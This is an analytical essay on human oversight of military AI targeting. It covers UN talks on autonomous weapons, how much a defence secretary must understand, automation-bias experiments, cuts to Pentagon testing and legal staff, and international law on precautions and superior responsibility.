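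The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It is not binding, but it contains a working definition, which follows the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but depends on what the weapon is *capable* of doing, whatever its designers built it for. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put the experts' understanding of the details on record that day. As in the US directive, a weapon sent against a specific group of targets differs from one that chooses targets within a whole class. The people who pick the group must be those "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack". If a minister had approved attacks on a class of vehicle a year earlier, the weapon would still be choosing its targets within that class.

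The definition doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, so the warehouse strike would be outside this text too.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report before its adoption. The final version still requires human control and judgment, but it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These cuts may affect a distant overseer, such as a minister, more than an operator who can watch the weapon, because the minister depends on evidence that it behaves predictably and on records that let someone trace what went wrong.

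### The positions of states and the Red Cross

The United States holds that existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the three arguments that US delegates repeat. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters most, in distinguishing fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. The second is that a fixed standard of control would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. The third is that people, including commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems, remain responsible in any case. In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

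The case for flexibility is reasonable, but the argument about responsibility is weaker, because someone can be held responsible for an attack that nobody thought about. The Lieber Institute's article cites Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, where officers often spent about twenty seconds on each proposed target, and warns that the flexible US standard could become "more formal than substantive".

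More than 70 states want a binding standard of human control throughout a weapon's life. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Supporters of new rules argue that existing law leaves gaps in accountability, as In den Bosch told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Austria said at a preparatory meeting in September that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia told the same meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods.

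The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, with stricter rules than the experts' draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. They could not attack a bus carrying soldiers or an ordinary warehouse storing ammunition, because these are military targets only while they are used that way. That use may end after the weapon is launched, and the weapon might not detect the change.

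China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control, Outlook India reports. The reported statement does not specify which humans should have control, or when. China has also supported negotiations at the UN.

### Whether an early approval could be enough

This doesn't settle how far from the attack the human may be. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people could exercise judgment and control "in a more indirect manner", before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft they debated in September 2026 referred to people exercising control "directly or indirectly".

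Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel said people could exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. The British delegate also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. On that reading, a software limit that keeps a weapon inside a boundary is also a form of control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns.

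Singapore objected to continuous control because missiles can arrive within seconds, leaving nobody time to intervene meaningfully while an air defence system is firing. The objection is persuasive, but it shows only that someone must decide beforehand, which could mean ten minutes or two years earlier. Unlike the secretary who approved the system's purchase, a ship's captain who switches it on can look at the radar and check which airliners are due.

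Bangladesh accepted the reference to indirect control but warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". If a minister's signature on a general approval were the only human involvement, it would be both remote and procedural. The ICRC agreed that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack".

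Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, gives a legal reason for looking at the particular attack. The duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully discharge it when they activate the weapon. A minister who approves the weapon long before then is even further from doing so. States that want autonomous weapons could reply that thorough testing makes the machine's own checks good enough, but someone would still have to know whether the test conditions resembled those at the place of the attack.

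A distant political approval would not be sufficient by itself under either British policy or the December draft. The British requirement applies "throughout the AI-lifecycle", and a single signature covers only one moment. The deciding words in the December draft are "those responsible for their use". The US proposal comes closer to allowing such an approval, because "good faith human judgement and care" does not specify whose judgment or when. The words "directly or indirectly" would let a minister's decision count as *part* of the control. For example, a minister could confine a weapon to the open sea, and a captain would then check whether the sea was clear.

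### The review conference of November 2026

The states could have begun work on a binding rule at the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks ran all night and broke down over Russian objections shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

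The conference agreed on a weaker mandate, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. A group of government experts has two years to write it and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

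The new group will therefore have to decide whether indirect control is enough and, if so, how indirect it may be. The group works by consensus, so the states that resisted stricter wording in September can block it again.

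## How much an overseer must understand

A minister who controls a weapon by limiting its use in advance has to choose sensible limits. Critics often object that a politician with no technical training can't do this.

### The argument from technical ignorance

Step by step, the objection runs as follows:

1. To oversee a system, a person must be able to detect its errors.
2. To detect its errors, a person must know about the system.
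3. A politically appointed defence secretary usually lacks this knowledge.
4. So the secretary does not oversee the system.

The first premise is nearly right, but the secretary doesn't have to detect the error personally. If an inspector discovers that the warehouse software shows three-week-old images and tells the secretary, who suspends it that afternoon, the two of them have overseen it together.

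The second premise is harder to assess because "know about the system" can mean at least four things.

| Kind of knowledge | What it would mean for the warehouse software | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | How engineers trained it to classify buildings | Developers |
| When it fails | It goes wrong when images are old or lorries load at night | Testers and experienced users |
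| What people use it for | An army that bought it for open desert now uses it in a town | Commanders and senior officials |
| Whom to believe | The programme manager calls it ready and a tester disagrees | Whoever has to decide |

People who call an official technically ignorant usually mean that the official doesn't know how the model works. Of the four kinds of knowledge, this is probably the least useful to a secretary. Developers have the most of it, and they still can't list in advance the buildings their model will get wrong. A person can also know when something fails without knowing how to build it. Pilots, for example, learn that an altimeter reads too high in very cold air, though few of them could make one.

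A secretary may know better than the engineers what the forces are using a system for, since a vendor's staff may never learn which campaign their model is used in. Deciding whom to believe is the one task the secretary can't fully delegate. A third adviser can help settle a disagreement between two others, but the secretary must then decide whether to believe the third.

So the third premise is true of most secretaries if it concerns how models work, but it needn't be true if it concerns a system's weaknesses. A good briefing could cover the main weaknesses of one system in an afternoon. A stronger version of the objection is that a secretary can't oversee a system without either knowing when it fails or having good grounds to believe someone who knows. This extends the knowledge condition from Sterz and colleagues to include knowledge that the secretary gets from other people.

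### Reactors and aircraft

Defenders of the secretary can reply that governments handle all complicated machinery this way. The US Navy has operated nuclear-powered submarines since the 1950s, under secretaries most of whom could not have designed a reactor. Secretaries also buy fighter aircraft without knowing how to calculate the lift on a wing. If oversight required personal expertise, no minister or general could oversee a modern armed force, since nobody understands all of its equipment.

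This reply defeats the simple version of the objection, but it depends on how the Navy manages its reactors. A single technical organisation controls reactor design, maintenance and crew training. Its director, who must have a technical background, normally serves for eight years and so outlasts most secretaries. The Navy also has decades of operating records. The example shows that a secretary can rely on experts when someone has built an organisation that deserves that trust.

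The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right. A secretary can do all of this without knowing any engineering. But someone must have kept a record of who was right, and agreement among experts means little if they all work for the programme they are judging.

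### What reliance on experts requires

A secretary therefore needs testers who don't depend on the programme. The officers who manage a weapon's development have a stake in its success, and so does the company that sells it. According to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren (2026)), Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after a series of failures, including test failures of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, a lawyer, cancelled the gun after further tests showed it wasn't good enough against the aircraft it would face. By then the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. To make that decision, Weinberger needed believable test results and the willingness to act on them, but he didn't need to understand the gun's radar.

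He also needed advisers who would tell him about problems, because their approval is informative only if they would have objected to a bad system. Suppose an adviser objects to 80 per cent of bad systems and 10 per cent of good ones. She approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so her approval multiplies the odds that a system is good by 4.5. If she fears for her job and objects to only 10 per cent of bad systems and 5 per cent of good ones, her approval raises the odds by only about 6 per cent. The secretary hears "yes" in both cases and may not know which kind of adviser is speaking.

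Finally, a secretary needs error rates in a form relevant to the decision, such as the share of flagged buildings that are not ammunition stores. Suppose the warehouse software is "95 per cent accurate", meaning that it correctly classifies 95 per cent of ammunition stores and 95 per cent of other buildings. In a city with 10,000 buildings, including 100 ammunition stores, it would find 95 of the stores but also flag 495 of the other 9,900 buildings. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 flagged buildings would hold ammunition.

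An official who hears "95 per cent accurate" could easily assume that 95 per cent of the recommended targets are genuine. The secretary should ask how many of the buildings the system recommends are correctly identified, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The secretary should also ask where and when the testers measured this, and on which version. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require a standard "model card" before the department awards a contract. The card would list the tests performed, the training data, the known ways the system fails and its suitable uses. A secretary could read it in ten minutes if it is written for decision-makers rather than engineers.

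### Why AI puts more strain on this arrangement

An AI model may be quite different six months after it passes inspection, whereas a submarine reactor stays much the same. This is especially likely under Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models, and each release may fail in new ways.

If a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, it gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, so they may be poor evidence of how the system will perform after an update or a move to a new region.

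The Pentagon's developmental testers, who test systems while engineers are still building them, describe similar problems in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Machine-learning systems often respond chaotically to small changes in their input. Testers can try an ordinary machine at a few speeds and temperatures and infer what happens in between, but they have no comparable theory for machine learning. Because these systems keep changing, the testers consider fixed configurations "a thing of the past" and want assessment to continue after fielding. They also say they don't yet have a formally approved policy for testing AI.

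A model can become less accurate in a new context even if nobody updates it. Americans for Responsible Innovation give the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on landscapes in Germany or Russia. It might give wrong answers there with full confidence, and its users might have no warning.

One advantage of software over aircraft is that testers can run a new model on a million stored images overnight, then run the next version on the same images to see what has changed. But stored images come from places and wars that the forces already know, so a secretary who approves a system for a new campaign needs to know how much of the evidence comes from similar conditions.

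By December 2025, six months before *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) came out, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had recommended more iterative testing throughout weapons development. The department fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the committee members' letter, the department had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

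### Experiments on people who take advice from AI

Green's evidence on human overseers came mostly from civilian agencies. Two newer experiments use a military task. Both test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, and algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.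 Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from AI. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

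These percentages measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer was sometimes right. Few participants also scored near the top of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was correct or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers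 and 18.2 per cent of the public's followed it.

The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public, who did so in 45.1 per cent. Some of these rejections may have come from participants' confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI, but the experiment couldn't separate the two.

Being a cadet significantly predicted whether a participant followed wrong advice, but AI background did not. So although the cadets scored higher on AI knowledge than the public, AI education may not have protected them. Military training, the academy's selection of students, or the three years between the surveys could explain the difference.

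Neither experiment tested senior officials, and little about identifying aircraft in seven seconds applies to a secretary, who may have weeks to decide and never sees the screen. Horowitz and Kahn describe the task as one for fairly junior personnel. Their results still give a reason to doubt that a short course on AI would make a secretary a better overseer, since a little knowledge of AI was associated with more reliance on it. The cadet study supports this doubt less strongly.

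One finding from West Point seems more relevant to a secretary. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, where well-tested systems tend to be better. In the experiment, though, the description of testing had no connection with whether the advice was right. A secretary has little to go on except such descriptions, so if a summary exaggerates how thorough the tests were, even a sensible secretary will trust the system too much.

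Kahn and colleagues also point out that troops with no bias of their own may over-rely on AI if standard procedures call for more trust in it than its accuracy warrants. They attribute such a failure to the upper levels of the organisation. A secretary can cause such a failure or order someone to look for it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for identifying friendly aircraft contributed to both incidents. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Organisational habit made these failures worse, because crews relied on the automatic settings by default.

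A British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused more on generic threats than on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles also covered many types from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat.

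Two accidents that killed people in combat are better evidence about war than students looking at pictures, but they are too few to show how often crews trust a machine too much. They do show that much of what went wrong was in place before the crew sat down. Other people had chosen the criteria, training and default settings, with more than a minute to decide.

No defence secretary could have been expected to check one Patriot battery's settings, but a secretary approving the force's plans could have asked how the system would treat friendly aircraft and who had tested that. Because the Patriot follows fixed rules, investigators could work out afterwards why it gave the wrong answer. If a trained model makes a mistake, they may not be able to find out why.

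If a secretary responded to the Patriot shootings with a general order to overrule the computer, crews might make more mistakes like that of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

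### Cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a large cut to the operational testing office. He limited it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, allowed it at most one senior executive, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

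The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 it had recovered to 45, according to GAO's figures. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, because some had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to watch others. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from roughly two to nearly four.

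Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. Losing contractor support also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They thought the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports several details that matter especially for AI. The office closed its directorate for emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space. It oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding, and some staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid required tests.

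Its deputy directors used to rank roughly level with two-star generals when they dealt with the services. More junior staff now do their work alongside other duties, although the director has said he is trying to raise the posts' grade. Their lower rank may make it harder for them to tell a general that his weapon isn't ready, even if their analysis is just as good.

In November 2025, Hegseth gave a broader justification for moving faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that troops are in danger while they wait years for a perfect weapon. This is reasonable, and independent testing can cause delay. But a secretary who deliberately accepts more risk needs to know how much, and the testing office is one of the few offices that could tell him. Assuming he wants to know, the policy makes good test reports more valuable to him.

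The harm from the cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office is uncertain. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services still do their own testing. Military Times notes that GAO found a greater risk, but no confirmed case, of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller office is less likely to find such a case.

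Outsiders also have less chance to check now. The committee members who wrote to Hegseth in August said that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. They asked what analysis the removal and the staff cuts were based on. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, although the Senate's defence bill would make the office responsible for checking how AI weapons perform in realistic conditions.

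### Military lawyers and other advisers

Military lawyers can ask what evidence supports a target, whether the forces are using a system within its approved limits, and whether a commander has taken the precautions the law requires. They can do this without being able to measure a model's error rate. Their advice is useful to a secretary only if they can give it even when it is unwelcome.

In February 2025 Trump and Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, the Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks earlier. Hegseth said he didn't want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". A lawyer who tells a commander not to strike could be seen as a roadblock, so other lawyers could reasonably wonder which advice would get them fired.

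In March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to review how they divide work between uniformed lawyers and civilian counsel. They had 45 days to report and six months to make changes. He argued that legal offices had become bloated and had pulled uniformed lawyers away from "advising commanders in the fight" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Under his plan, uniformed lawyers would focus on operations, military justice and the law of armed conflict, while civilians would handle work such as acquisitions and personnel (Federal News Network, *DoD launches review of legal offices*, 2026).

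The review of military lawyers could improve oversight of AI targeting by putting more lawyers near the people who choose targets. Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former military lawyer, told Defense One (*Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs*, 2026) that he agreed some of the military lawyers' work belonged with civilians, and that he hoped the department would move these lawyers closer to commanders without reducing their number. Other lawyers suspected the review was meant to shift legal decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. US law forbids the department to interfere with the independent advice the top uniformed lawyers give to the service secretaries.

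The Air Force had 1,236 military lawyers in late 2025, slightly more than it had a year earlier, and the Navy's numbers also rose. But in 2025 the administration approved temporarily posting more than 600 military lawyers as immigration judges, which seems inconsistent with Hegseth's complaint about civilian work.

In May 2026 he also created a standing panel to review the whole military legal system and put the department's general counsel in charge of convening it. He wrote that the review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of its legal experts. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer and a critic of the administration, told Defense One that serving lawyers said nobody was asking for their views on legal opinions about the Iran war (*Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system*, 2026). His account is second-hand, but if it is right, more lawyers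 near commanders wouldn't help much with the largest legal questions.

In July Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He cited family reasons, and there is no evidence that anyone forced him out. Rutledge, reporting for ProPublica, described his departure as one of a series of early exits by senior officers and lawyers. Several experts told her that the pattern worried them more than any single case.

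In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the department's chief AI office, which had reported to him, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, as part of the push to adopt AI faster. The same under secretary is in charge of the developmental testers. This arrangement may help engineers fix problems early, but it makes one official responsible both for spreading AI and for some of the checks on it, so a separate operational testing office becomes more important.

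The cuts to civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands affect the evidence from war rather than from tests. Tests show how often software misclassifies buildings on a range or in stored images. To learn how often it did so in a war, investigators have to go back to the strikes, find out who was inside the buildings, and compare that with how the software classified the buildings and what the officers believed. When those investigators leave, a secretary who asks for the error rate of AI-assisted strikes has to depend more on the commands that ordered those strikes.

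## Whether legal responsibility amounts to control

A defence secretary can be responsible for military AI without controlling it, although governments often argue that this responsibility puts a human in control. An official may be "responsible" because they have duties before an attack, or because they face punishment or dismissal after one. Neither shows that the official controlled the attack. Under the main legal doctrine about leaders, they can be punished precisely because they failed to control their forces.

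### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places its main duties to protect civilians on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians, and decide against attacking if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military.

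A secretary who approves a strike on a sensitive target decides upon an attack and takes on these duties, but one who only approved the warehouse software a year before the warehouse strike did not plan or decide upon that strike. In a talk published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, a speaker said that the duty falls on people with both the authority and the practical capability to take precautions. A secretary has the authority to check any target but rarely the capability to check a particular building. Switzerland ratified the Protocol with a reservation that limited the detailed duties to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but withdrew the reservation in 2005.

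Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006) argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this duty has legal force of its own and covers troop movements and other activities before combat. The duty could therefore apply to a secretary's orders for a campaign, but probably not to a decision to buy software.

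Quéguiner accepts that people who decide on attacks usually depend on information from others. He thinks everyone involved is responsible for their own failures: intelligence services for unreliable information, and decision-makers for choosing wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith when the information was reliable. He adds that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information. An officer who knowingly relied on three-week-old images of the warehouse would struggle to show she had done everything feasible. If the software hid the dates from her, more of the fault would lie with the people who designed and bought it, and Article 57 doesn't clearly apply to them.

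The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so Article 57 doesn't bind it as a treaty. It accepts a duty to take feasible precautions under customary law, which arises from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation, but it disputes some of the details. For example, according to the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), the defence department long denied that customary law requires attackers to presume that people and objects are civilian. In July 2023 it adopted such a presumption for "commanders and other decision-makers" and described it as customary law, though the manual lets the department change its interpretation.

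The phrase "other decision-makers" seems broad enough to include a secretary who approves a target. But the presumption no longer applies when there is information that the target is military, and a software label reading "ammunition store" counts as such information. The presumption therefore protects the families in the warehouse only if someone asks how reliable the label is.

### The review of new weapons

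Under Article 36 of the same Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The words "means or method" could arguably cover targeting software that isn't a weapon.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Calling the US procedure an "Article 36 review", as the Lieber Institute does in its 2026 account of the US position, is therefore a little misleading.

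Buchan thinks the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified, also create a binding duty to review new weapons before fielding them. The Conventions oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, which in his view they can't do without such reviews. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which also applies while a weapon is still under study. If he is right, a defence secretary could not lawfully abolish the US reviews just by changing department policy.

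A state may leave the review to a committee or a single official. Buchan writes that reviewers need legal expertise and a "good grasp" of the weapon, including its training and test results, though they don't have to be engineers. That is more technical understanding than US law requires of the secretary. He sees the review as a way to tell commanders how to use a complex system lawfully, as well as to keep unlawful weapons out. For instance, a reviewer might approve the warehouse software only for images less than a day old. The U.S. Department of Defense's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) likewise describes legal reviews as an opportunity to consider good practice in how people and machines work together.

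### What makes a superior criminally responsible

A commander can violate these duties without committing a war crime, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* notes. Leaders can be criminally liable for ordering crimes or, under the doctrine of superior responsibility, for failing to deal with crimes by their subordinates. Being a minister does not exempt a leader from this liability. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines superior responsibility separately for military commanders and civilian superiors.

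| Element | Military commander, or a person effectively acting as one | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Forces under the commander committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction | Subordinates committed such a crime |
| Control | Effective command and control, or effective authority and control | Effective authority and control, including over the activities the crimes concerned |
| Knowledge | Knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
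| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation | Same |
| Connection | The crimes were "a result of" the failure to exercise control properly, a phrase that judges read differently | Same |

Effective control means the real ability to prevent or punish crimes. A minister whose army ignores him lacks it, whatever his title.

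The tests for military commanders and civilian superiors differ most in what the superior must have known. The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* calls the civilian test the higher standard, meaning that prosecutors have more to prove. Suppose an aid group writes to a secretary that officers at one base seem to be approving strikes on homes without caring who is inside. A military commander who received that letter should probably have investigated, and might be guilty of failing to find out. A civilian superior would be guilty only if the letter clearly indicated crimes and he consciously disregarded it. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, which the ICRC quotes in a legal fact sheet, the test for all superiors is whether they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach.

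It is unclear which column describes a US defence secretary. The secretary is a civilian by law but gives operational orders to combatant commanders, so a prosecutor could argue that the secretary was effectively acting as a military commander. A defence minister who runs only budgets and staffing would more clearly be a civilian superior. The civilian test also gives a secretary an incentive to avoid receiving reports, because a secretary can't consciously disregard a report they never received.

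The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, even by nationals of non-member states, but the US government rejects that claim. Congress wrote a version of superior responsibility, with a "should have known" test, into the law on military commissions, but those commissions try foreign enemy fighters, not American officials.

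### Yamashita, Hirota and Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when his troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. He said he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945 for failing to control his troops, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. In the passage that the ICRC reproduces, the Court concluded that a commander must take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control his troops.

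Justice Frank Murphy argued in dissent that US forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and had then prosecuted him for lacking that control. If Murphy was right about the facts, Yamashita was held legally responsible and executed for crimes he could not have stopped. Few lawyers would now defend such a strict standard, and Article 28 excludes it by requiring effective control.

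Koki Hirota, a civilian, was Japan's foreign minister when Japanese troops massacred civilians in Nanjing in 1937 and 1938. He received reports of the killings, raised them with the War Ministry and accepted its assurances that they would stop. Reports kept arriving for at least a month. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal held that he should have insisted in cabinet on immediate action, and that relying on assurances he knew to be false was criminal negligence. It sentenced him to death for this and for his part in planning aggressive war. One judge, Bert Röling, would have acquitted him.

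Hirota had no authority over the army, so he would probably escape conviction under Article 28. A defence secretary who accepted the same kind of assurances would have a weaker excuse, because a secretary can order the killing to stop.

Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who became his country's defence minister in 2023, led a militia that he sent into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president. His men murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted him as a person effectively acting as a military commander, so he was not judged under the more lenient test for civilian superiors, even though he was a politician. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. It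 also held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, only those that are necessary and reasonable.

The appeal did not settle whether prosecutors must show that the commander's failure caused the crimes. A commenter on the ICC Forum argues that they need not, because the text can mean that the failure results in the commander's *responsibility* rather than in the crime. If causation is required, a distant leader is even better protected, because it is hard to prove what a better order from the capital would have changed.

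In all three cases the charge was that control had been missing. A conviction under Article 28 would mean that a leader had enough control to act and did not use it properly. A secretary's exposure to such a conviction therefore seems to be poor evidence that the secretary is exercising control.

### When the subordinate is software

Superior responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. Under the International Criminal Court's rules, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge, which courts do not attribute to software. If the officer who approves the warehouse strike honestly but mistakenly believes that the building holds ammunition, the officer has usually committed no crime either. The secretary then has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however careless the department was in fielding the system.

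For example, in October 2015 the crew of a US gunship, operating without AI, mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. The US military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none of them.

Some of the other elements fit software better than others. A secretary can prevent further harm by suspending a system, perhaps more easily than by restraining an army. But no one can punish a system in a way that deters other systems. The knowledge element is also hard to apply. If a test report shows that most of the buildings a system flags hold no ammunition, that is evidence of a bad product but not clear evidence that anyone is committing a crime.

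A prosecutor might base a case on the error rate. The Lieber Institute cites a reported error rate of 10 per cent for Israel's Lavender system. An official who approves 1,000 recommendations from such a system should expect about 100 to be wrong. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", and 100 errors in 1,000 seems to fit that description. The defence would answer that the crime is *intentionally* directing attacks against civilians, and that the official believed each target was probably a fighter. The defence's reading of the text seems better, though a court could still find some of the attacks unlawful because the attackers hadn't done enough to verify the targets.

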